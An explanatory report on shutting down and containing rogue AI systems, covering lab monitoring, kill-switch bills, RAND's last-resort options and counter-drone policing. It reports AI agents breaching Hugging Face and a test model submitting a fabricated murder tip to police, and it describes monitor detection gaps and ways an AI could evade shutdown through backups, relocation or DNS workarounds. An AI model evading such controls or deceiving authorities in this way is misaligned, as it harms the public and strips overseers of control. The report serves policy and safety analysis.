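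OpenAI has since changed its procedure. A monitoring AI reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Agents can also do a lot in 30 minutes. Those in the Hugging Face attack took 17,000 actions over five days, an average of about 70 every half-hour.

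A pause rule works only if the monitor detects the behaviour that should trigger it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor detected eight of the attacks every time and another 20 not once. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Businesses that use agents can also stop them without the developer's help. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Operators can use it to stop a single request or a whole company's account. MuleSoft claims the block works even if the agent tries to evade it, but a business would struggle to block a password that the agent has stolen from another company.

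### Cutting power, isolating networks and destroying hardware

Data centres are designed to keep running when the power fails. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators can run for as long as fuel lasts. Cloud companies also move work automatically to other sites, so a power company that disconnected a data centre might cause the AI to restart somewhere else. To shut the AI down, the data centre's operator would have to turn off the generators and the automatic transfer as well. A hospital that keeps its records at the site could then lose access to them in the middle of a shift.

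Isolating a network is often quicker, because engineers only have to disconnect its outside links, but it can still be disruptive. In May 2021, criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's office computers with ransomware, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast to keep the infection from spreading to the pipeline's controls. The shutdown lasted about five days, and many filling stations ran out of petrol. Isolation also doesn't stop an AI already inside the network from sending commands to the machines there.

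Some governments can disconnect most of a country from the internet. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt ordered its internet companies to stop service, and most did so within an hour. The shutdown lasted about five days. One provider, Noor, stayed online for most of that time, and a single provider might be enough to keep an AI system connected. Egypt's shutdown would also have done little to stop copies of the system running in other countries.

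Armed forces could destroy the computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on large AI training runs. A government has little reason to bomb a site on its own territory if police can enter and engineers can switch it off. A strike makes more sense against a site in a country that refuses to act, but it would probably kill staff and could start a war. It might also destroy the records that investigators need to find other copies of the system.

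Destroying one data centre would probably not stop an AI system that had prepared for an attack, because the system would have backups elsewhere. In March 2021, a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud and took millions of websites offline, but customers with backups in other locations could restore their sites.

AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence would let a government or manufacturer shut down an AI system without finding every copy of it. CNAS, an American think tank, proposed such chips in 2024. If the licences were not renewed, the chips would stop wherever they were. Versions of the technology exist, according to Axios, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to build them into all the most advanced chips. Chips already in use without this licensing lock would keep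 working. Anyone who stole the licensing key could also shut down hospitals and power companies that relied on AI.

### Why openly released models are harder to withdraw

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can suspend an account or stop the service. Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, it can remove the download page, but people who already have the file can run it without an account, change it and pass it on. Nobody has a complete list of the copies, and an offline computer would not receive an order to delete its copy.

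Governments could ban possession of a dangerous model. Law-abiding companies would probably delete it, but criminals and uncooperative states could keep it. Cloud companies could also refuse to run it, which would be more effective against the largest models because few people own enough chips to run them. A smaller model that runs on one good computer would be almost impossible to withdraw.

Withdrawal would also take a tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. It is better to decide whether a model is too dangerous before its release, because a mistake is very hard to correct afterwards.

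### The AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to maintain a working off switch. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the largest ones to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system through a hosted or similar service if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year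 after that.

Covered companies would need the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The department could order them to act after any of these incidents, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
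- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Investigators would need the preserved weights, but the company would have to guard them closely, since anyone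 who stole them could start the system again.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company earning $500 million a year from its system, the higher fine would take more than 14 days' revenue for each day of defiance. For one earning $50 billion a year, it would take about 15% of a day's revenue, which might not be enough to make the company obey. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

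Lieu mainly argues that the government had no suitable power when it wanted to act in June. Lieu writes that Washington had to improvise with a trade measure and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill's graduated orders would provide options between the two. Officials could, for example, have told Anthropic to disable one ability while leaving the rest of the model available.

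It is less clear that the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as a response to that incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's definition of red-teaming, a kind of adversarial test, requires a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left it. Congress could settle this by covering any incident that harms people or computers outside the test.

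The reporting deadline is also long. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 24 hours for the most urgent cases under California's law. The department could issue an order sooner if it learned of the incident some other way, but a company under attack might not know whose AI was responsible.

A shutdown could hurt people if a hospital or power company depended on the model. The bill requires the department to consider this risk when it writes the rules. The bill's suggested measures include slowing a system down, disabling one ability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the fault that caused the emergency and someone has tested it with the hospital's equipment.

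Critics of stricter AI controls in general say they could make American companies less competitive, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that cars can go fast because they have brakes. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers who would otherwise be afraid to use the agents. That seems plausible for banks and hospitals, which have to explain failures to regulators. It is less convincing as an argument for a law, because companies would already have a good commercial reason to build the switch.

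The bill would do little about open-weight models. Many of their developers would fall below the revenue threshold, and none could shut down copies running on other people's computers. Rep. Ted Lieu said in a CNBC interview, republished by his office, that it was urgent to deal with advanced closed models because they were already hacking other companies. This is a fair reason to start with closed models, but it leaves an obvious gap if open models catch up.

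The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If that fails, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their leadership. But President Trump could veto it, and his administration has opposed what it considers overly burdensome AI regulation.

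### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in new clause 12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let regulations give the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that the data centre uses or makes available. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents.

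The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include severe, large-scale harm to human life and large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction. If officials then closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could change the requirements or order compensation.

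Some of the amendment's most useful provisions apply before an emergency. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication with the government and practise a shutdown. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and fix the cause before restarting. The American bill sets out the order in more detail, but does not require operators to practise.

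The amendment would not let a British minister switch off a model in an American data centre, even if British hospitals were using it. Like Australia's plan for cyberattacks, it applies only when a computer system fails, so it might not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The House of Commons debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June. According to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), some MPs worried more about off switches in foreign hands. One said Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Fable 5 as an example of the risk of depending on another country's technology. A British off switch would also need strong protection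 to keep it out of foreign hands.

By August the bill had reached the House of Lords, where members were still proposing changes (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The shutdown power would become law only if both Houses accepted it.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A shutdown order works only if someone can find the system and the people running it obey. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Michael Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened the government or humanity.

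The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground. The pulse creates sudden voltages in wires, which can damage the electronics connected to them. It can peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. In 1962, an American nuclear test above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

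A weak pulse can cover a very large area, but Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces more than 75% of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. He assumes, as an example, that an attack would have to cover 10% of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land:

150,000,000 × 0.10 = 15,000,000 square kilometres

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The United States has more than 150 nuclear warheads, but it would need enough ones of a suitable design and enough missiles to deliver them. The calculation assumes that the affected areas fit together without overlapping. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them. A capable AI could use that time to move its work or disconnect equipment.

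Shielding makes the result very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, which would cut the 500 volts to 50. Many data centres are built roughly this way, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much damage an attack would do is to carry one out.

An electromagnetic pulse might harm human defences more than the AI. Long power lines pick up far more of the pulse's energy than short wires do, so it could cause widespread blackouts. These might stop a data centre once its generators ran out of fuel, but they would also disrupt hospitals, telephones and the people trying to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover before people did.

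Other nuclear powers would also see American warheads heading towards their territory. Without a credible explanation beforehand, they could hardly tell the attack from the start of a nuclear war and might fire back. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that an attack could overcome all these problems. If the government knew which data centres the AI was using, cutting their power would do much less damage.

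### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop a rogue AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so a government would have to disrupt its traffic routing, address lookup or cable connections.

Networks direct traffic by exchanging information about which addresses they can reach, using a system called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If the largest network companies all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. Facebook withdrew its own by mistake in October 2021 and was unreachable for about six hours. To do this worldwide, the United States would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic systems might also detect the change and reverse it. A capable AI could then look for other routes through smaller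 networks.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names, such as a hospital's web address, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all countries friendly to it, which makes DNS the most practical part of the internet to shut down. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could store the numbers itself and stop relying on DNS. People would find that much harder, and might lose more from the shutdown than the AI did.

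An AI would find it harder to avoid physical cables, but there are far too many to cut them all. Networks connect at more than 1,000 internet exchange points, and companies have built or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. The AI could still use satellites, connections within a country and the private cables of large technology companies. These links might be too slow for copying a large model quickly, but they could still carry short instructions, which need very little capacity.

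Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, organising that work without the internet while coping with the loss of services that depend on it.

### Using AI to hunt AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of program that could spread from computer to computer to fight a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would try to find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to break into computers belonging to others, including hospitals and foreign governments.

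In 2003, someone attempted something similar with a simpper program, a computer worm called Welchia. It removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the software update that blocked it, but created so much traffic that it also disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy. Unlike the programs Vermeer describes, Welchia had no intelligence and could not change its methods.

An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI may be too slow to catch it if humans must approve every step. If people give the hunter more freedom, they may end up with two AI systems they can't control. They could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to disable the hunter. The hunter could have an important advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

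Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. He suggests that governments might combine all three, using hunter programs first, then restricting the internet, and keeping nuclear weapons as a last resort. The hunter programs would need to come first because an internet shutdown would also keep them from reaching new computers.

### What RAND left out

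The paper covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone. It therefore leaves out cutting power to data centres and separating networks, which are more likely to be useful in a smaller emergency. Vermeer briefly considered powerful microwaves and missile strikes on power stations or computers, but excluded them because they would be hard to use worldwide. He did not examine whether people could deter, threaten or persuade a rogue AI.

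Local shutdowns are still worth pursuing despite Vermeer's pessimism about the three last resorts. If an AI runs in four known data centres in four countries, their governments could cut the power to all of them without detonating a nuclear weapon or shutting down the internet. Vermeer recommends planning this cooperation before a crisis. Each government would need to know who can enter the building, how to stop the generators and which hospitals use the site. The governments would also have to agree on when to act, since the first shutdown could warn the remaining copies.

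## How police and armed forces would fight drones, robots and human accomplices

Shutting down an AI system does not stop the people it has hired or bring down a drone that is already in the air. Police would have to find the people, and police or soldiers would have to stop the machines. Much of this is ordinary police work, because a plumber who removes a safety valve has a phone, a van and a bank account that police can try to trace, whoever hired him.

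### Finding accomplices

Suppose a care home resident scalds herself after a plumber has removed the valve that mixes cold water into the hot. Detectives would ask the plumber who booked the job, read the messages on his phone and ask his bank which account paid him. The same account may have paid other people, so police could warn other homes, arrest anyone who knew the purpose of the work and seize their tools and computers before a second attack.

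The booking may also lead investigators to an account with an AI company. Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* explains how they can ask for the company's records. Under US law, investigators can get a user's name and email address with a subpoena or court order, but they may need a search warrant for the conversations. Anthropic may also disclose data without any of these if it believes this is necessary to prevent an emergency. One of its reports on government requests lists no emergency requests, so investigators may rarely have used this faster route. For an open-weight model, police would have to find and seize the computer it runs on.

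British police have already dealt with a crime that strangers arranged online, though no AI was involved. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held equipment for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken instructions over Telegram from accounts linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A court sentenced him to 17 years in October 2025, but his contacts abroad remained out of reach. Police would find an AI recruiter equally hard to reach, and it could advertise for new helpers within hours of an arrest. Arrests would still remove the people it relied on, and publicity about long sentences might deter others.

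Cutting off the money could slow the recruitment of accomplices. After Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom to criminals in 2021, the FBI traced the payment through bitcoin's public records and recovered 63.7 of about 75 bitcoins. It could seize them only because it had the key to the digital wallet. Without a key, investigators can often see where the money is but need an exchange or a bank to freeze it.

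Police may want to use AI in such investigations, and suppliers can restrict that too. Gizmodo describes an Anthropic usage policy that prohibits customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent. American law enforcement agencies reportedly found the policy too restrictive. The policy would make it harder to find an accomplice, but it also protects people from a government that wants to track its critics.

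### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Investigators also have to decide which reports to believe. On 18 July 2026 a website that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia received a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had made up. The supposed witness claimed to remember a person "matching the description" near the scene.

According to Anthropic's account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company had told the model to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. After reading the transcript, Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to be producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change that view.

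The tip contained clues that it was false. The web page had not described a suspect, so there was no description to match. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the message asked police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields blank. The police system flagged it as spam, and it never reached investigators. This was a good result, but it is little evidence of how the filter would handle a better-written tip.

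Anthropic took much longer to notice the tip, discovering it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and telling the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The Japanese technology site @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* says the company told the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. Anthropic had begun reviewing its test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and adding tests on live websites only later. It has cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work.

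Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. Geo News points out that Pennsylvania's offence of knowingly giving police false information applies to "a person". The model is not a person, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it.

An AI system could get someone killed without using a robot, by making a convincing false report to police. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot Andrew Finch dead at his front door after a caller invented a hostage-taking at his address. An AI system could also send so many false tips that police miss real ones. If a detective needed 20 minutes to check each tip, 1,000 false ones would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

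Police can ask tipsters for unpublished details, or call back on a number they already have. They can also limit how many forms one computer may submit. Requiring proof of identity would stop more false tips, but it would deter witnesses who are afraid of the killer.

### What Europol found and what it imagined

Europol, the European Union's police agency, examined how drones and robots might change crime and policing in a report published on 8 December 2025. The report combines evidence about current crime with scenarios for 2035. News coverage tended to focus on the scenarios, which include swarms of drones, rioters attacking robots and wider use of drones by organised criminals. Hart (2025), a reporter for The Verge, notes that Europol presents the document as foresight, meaning that it describes what police might prepare for without showing how likely any of it is.

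Some drone pilots now sell their services to criminals online, according to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, so a criminal can use a drone without owning one. Police use drones and robots to watch suspects, map crime scenes, search for missing people and deal with explosives. The limits of these machines include short battery life, little autonomy and dependence on their manufacturers, according to Riehle's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (2026).

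Drone disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, according to a Euronews count cited in the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*. The number of drones may not have risen as much, because airports have to respond to sightings before anyone knows what the objects were. In December 2018, reported sightings disrupted London's Gatwick Airport over three days. Police arrested an innocent couple, later paid them compensation and never found a culprit.

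Europol therefore wants police to start by checking whether a reported drone is unusual. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* quotes its advice to compare sightings with civilian and military radar and with the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Europol also recommends separating reports of small drones from reports of large, long-range ones. Small drones seen in two distant cities on the same night probably have different pilots, but a single large drone could have flown over both cities.

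### How to stop a hostile drone

Police or soldiers who defend a site against a drone have to complete several steps in a very short time:

1. Detect it. Radar picks up its movement, radio receivers pick up its signals, and microphones or cameras may hear or see it. Small drones are hard to tell from birds on radar.
2. Identify it. Operators check whether it is broadcasting an identity, look at it through a camera and try to see whether it carries anything.
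3. Track it. The sensors have to update its position often enough to aim a weapon or predict where it will go.
4. Stop it. Someone with the legal authority chooses a method that will not do more harm than the drone.
5. Recover it. Investigators examine the wreckage and look for the pilot.

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers two kilometres in 72 seconds. If officers spend 40 seconds identifying it and getting permission to act, they have 32 seconds left. A laser that needs eight seconds for each target could then stop four drones, so six of a group of ten would get through.

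The method also has to suit the drone. A drone that follows a programmed route, chooses its own path or trails a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link to its pilot.

| Method | How it works | Against a drone with no radio link | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Drowns out the pilot's commands | Fails | Can disrupt other radio equipment nearby |
| Taking over the control link | Sends false commands so that the drone lands | Fails | Works only on types of drone the defender knows |
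| Jamming satellite navigation | Makes the drone lose its position | Works only if the drone relies on satellites | Can endanger aircraft |
| Nets | Tangle the propellers | Works | Very short range |
| Guns | Break the drone apart | Works | Missed shots come down somewhere |
| Interceptor drones and missiles | Ram the target or explode beside it | Works | Falling wreckage, and limited stocks |
| Lasers | Burn through the casing | Works | Fog and smoke weaken the beam, which can endanger aircraft |

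Radio receivers cannot detect a drone that sends no signals, but microphones can pick up the sound of its engine. Ukraine has built a network of nearly 10,000 inexpensive microphones to detect long-range drones this way. Powerful microwaves can disable several drones at once by disrupting their electronics, but microwave weapons have a short range and can affect other equipment. The American company Epirus said its microwave weapon brought down 49 drones with one pulse in a demonstration in August 2025.

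Police also want to keep the drone intact, because its memory may show where it took off and who controlled it. Taking over its control link is the best way to do that, and a net is usually better than a gun. Europol complains that most counter-drone equipment comes from the military and destroys the target. When a drone is over a crowded stadium, police have good reason to prefer jamming or a takeover, but both methods fail against drones that fly without a remote pilot, which are the kind an AI system would be most likely to use.

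Mistakes can also cause disruption. In February 2026, US authorities briefly closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas. INTERPOL's *Defending against drones in the air and at sea* attributes the closure to a suspected cartel drone. American news reports instead attributed it to a disagreement among officials over the safety of an anti-drone laser, and said one of the laser's targets had been a party balloon.

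Buyers often cannot tell how well a counter-drone system will work outside a demonstration. INTERPOL is the main police partner in COURAGEOUS2, an EU project to standardise tests of these systems. Unmanned Airspace's *New ENACT report outlines EU programme responses to evolving counter-drone challenges* says other EU-funded projects have combined different sensors into single systems. Combining sensors should reduce false alarms, because an operator can check a radar signal against a camera image.

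### Stopping a robot or a car

Ground robots are easier to stop than drones, since a wall or a locked door is enough for most of them. In March 2024, Massachusetts police sent a robot dog called Roscoe into a house where a man had barricaded himself. The man knocked it over and shot it three times, and police lost contact with it. Shooting a robot would be dangerous in a hospital, but staff could instead press its emergency stop button, shut a door or wait about two hours for the battery to run down. If the attacker has changed the robot's software, the button won't work unless it cuts the power directly.

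Cars are much harder to stop because they are heavy and fast. Security planners block them with steel posts called bollards, which are commonly tested by driving a 7.2-tonne lorry into one at 64 km/h. That lorry has nearly eight times the kinetic energy of the earlier example's 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h. But bollards protect only the places where they are installed. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people while the city was replacing the street's faulty bollards.

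Police can puncture a car's tyres with spikes or block it with heavier vehicles. They can also ask the company operating a driverless taxi to stop it. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, because the software stopped the car when it detected an obstruction. An attacker who controlled the software could remove that response, so police could not rely on cones in a serious attack.

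None of these methods would work against a whole fleet. The earlier example of a malicious update gave an attacker control of 90,000 moving cars in the United States. If stopping each car took four officers, police would need 360,000 officers at once, roughly half of all state and local police in the country, counting those off duty. The manufacturer would have to send a corrected update or cut the cars' data connection. A car might keep following its last instructions after losing the connection, so a mechanical brake pedal would still be the most useful protection for anyone inside.

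### Who may act at home

Until recently, an American police officer who jammed a drone could have committed a federal crime. US law treats drones as aircraft, restricts jamming and prohibits intercepting other people's communications. Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security in 2018, but not city police. The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extended the exemption to state and local police and prison officers, who must complete federal training and use approved equipment. The act did not exempt the private companies that own most power stations, so they still have to call the police.

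German police have similar gaps. In October 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to let the Federal Police stop drones by jamming them, disabling them with lasers or shooting them down. In November it approved a second bill, meant to make it easier for the armed forces to help. The Federal Police guard airports and railways, while each state's police handle most other places. This division matters because a drone can cross from one area to the other in seconds.

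European governments are also discussing common rules. *JHA Council Discusses Internal Security Implications of Drones* (Wahl, 2025) reports that EU home affairs ministers considered better coordination, shared technical standards and more research funding at their meeting on 8 December 2025. Europol says current rules mainly cover drones with a remote pilot and give little guidance on who is accountable when an autonomous drone breaks the law.

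Many countries limit the use of soldiers at home because governments have used armies against their own people. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally prohibits the armed forces from enforcing the law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president use troops against rebellion or serious violence within the country. A president would probably argue that a deadly attack by AI-controlled machines qualifies, but no court has considered the question. Troops are also allowed to protect their own bases from drones.

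Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the armed forces could not shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would treat the innocent people on board as objects. That objection does not apply to a drone without passengers, although falling wreckage could kill someone on the ground. In Britain, police can ask the armed forces for help, as they did at Gatwick, where the Royal Air Force supplied counter-drone equipment. Such arrangements give police the equipment without giving soldiers general authority over civilians, but they can take too long to set up when a drone is already approaching an airport.

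### The cost of shooting down drones

An army can win every encounter with cheap drones and still run out of weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that one of Russia's long-range Shahed drones costs about $35,000. US Army budget documents put the price of a PAC-3 MSE, the newest missile for the Patriot air defence system, at about $4 million:

$4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

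The defender therefore spends about 114 times as much as the attacker, even if every missile hits. That can still be worthwhile when the drone is heading for a hospital or a power station that would cost far more to replace. But the defender can run out of missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of these missiles in 2025. Firing one at each of the 810 drones and decoys that Russia launched on one September night would have used up more than a year's production.

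Ukrainian companies make a cheaper weapon, small interceptor drones that cost roughly $2,500 each. If half of them hit, stopping each Shahed takes two on average and costs $5,000, one-seventh of the Shahed's price. Stopping 810 drones would take about 1,620 interceptors. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of making at least 1,000 a day, a rate that would replace them in less than two days. But interceptors need crews and good radar, and they struggle to catch the faster, jet-powered versions of the Shahed.

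Lasers have the lowest cost per shot. Britain's defence ministry says its DragonFire laser uses about £10 of electricity per shot. But the laser itself is expensive, and it can hit only one target at a time, which must be in its line of sight.

Attackers can make the defender waste shots by sending decoys. Russia mixes Shahed attack drones with cheap foam and plywood drones that look similar on radar. A commander who waits to find out which drones carry explosives may lose the chance to stop them. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, many of them decoys, and NATO sent fighter jets that shot down up to four. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish jet had gone astray and hit a house.

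An attacker can also send more drones than the defence can engage at once. By Ukraine's count, 63 of the 810 drones and decoys in the September raid got through. If the other 747 were the most Ukraine's defences could have stopped that night, 873 would have got through in a raid twice as large, almost 14 times as many. An AI system with a limited supply of drones would therefore have reason to use them all at once against one place.

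Expensive missiles are still needed to stop faster weapons, but stocks of these missiles are small. CNN reported in July 2025 that the United States had fired 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. This was about a quarter of its stock, and it had produced only 11 in the previous year. An enemy that made the United States use such missiles against drones would leave it exposed to faster weapons.

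### Commanding forces when networks fail

Air defence depends on communication, because the radar that detects a drone is often far from the crew that shoots it down. On 24 July 2025 a software failure, not an attack, interrupted the American satellite internet service Starlink for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the whole front. Units that relied on Starlink lost video from their drones.

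An AI system that had broken into officers' phones could do more damage by listening in than by cutting off their communications. For example, it could learn which data centre the government planned to shut down and move its work elsewhere first. To reduce this risk, commanders could plan in rooms without connected devices and send orders by courier or over dedicated wired telephone lines. These methods are slow, so they suit a planned raid better than the defence of a city against drones.

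Armed forces also need to know that an order is genuine. An attacker could copy a commander's voice and order an air defence crew to stop firing, or a patrol to leave a power station unguarded. Code words kept on paper and a call back through a second channel would defeat a simple imitation, if soldiers used them even when tired.

If contact fails completely, local commanders can follow written orders issued in advance. A crew might have permission to shoot down any drone that enters a closed area. This lets the crew keep defending the area, but they would not know if the government had since opened it to drones carrying medicine. Manual methods also take practice. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because satellite navigation could fail.

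### Relying on the same AI suppliers

The AI system that causes an emergency could come from a company whose models the armed forces also use. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, and in July 2025 it separately gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a contract worth up to $200 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) lists the contract among its cases of concern because of a claim that it "came out of nowhere" and that xAI had no track record.

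A model on a classified network runs separately from the public version, so someone who broke into the public service would not automatically reach the military one. But both versions may come from the same training. If that training had given the model a hidden tendency to deceive its users, separating the networks would not remove it. Officers might then have to stop using the model just when they needed it to sort through radar data, and the supplier's staff would be best able to examine it.

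Access to a supplier can also end for political reasons. According to The American Prospect, the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out early in 2026 over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. The deadline suggests the Pentagon thought it might need as long as six months to replace one supplier in an orderly way, but in an attack it might have only hours.

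Using several suppliers would help, though their models could share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data. Armed forces could also keep older models they have already tested, and hold exercises in which staff work without AI. European police have a related problem because companies outside the EU lead the development of drones and other unmanned systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, Europol sees a risk of critical dependence on foreign suppliers.

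### What existing forces could contain

Police could probably contain a plot with a few hired helpers, especially if one of them becomes suspicious and reports it. They could also deal with the 54 humanoid robots within an attacker's reach in the earlier example, since these would be scattered around the world. Trained officers with jamming equipment can manage a single ordinary drone at an airport or a major event. If the drone were controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, it could get past many of those officers, and most schools and waterworks have no counter-drone equipment.

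A long campaign with thousands of drones would overwhelm any police force. Ukraine has shown that an army can stop most of them, but it built its defences over years of war and still loses people and power stations. A country without such defences would do much worse in the first weeks. To keep attacking, the attacker would need factories and launch crews, and an air force can bomb factories once it has found them. An AI system with no territory of its own would therefore be far easier to outlast than Russia.

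Weapons would be of little use against a hijacked fleet of cars or a contagious disease. Soldiers could deliver supplies and guard hospitals while engineers and doctors worked to end the emergency. The worst case for the armed forces would be an attack in which an AI system had already altered their radar data, orders or supply records. They would have to disconnect the affected systems before they could trust the information on their screens, and many units have never practised fighting without those systems.

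## Civil defence: how households and essential services would cope

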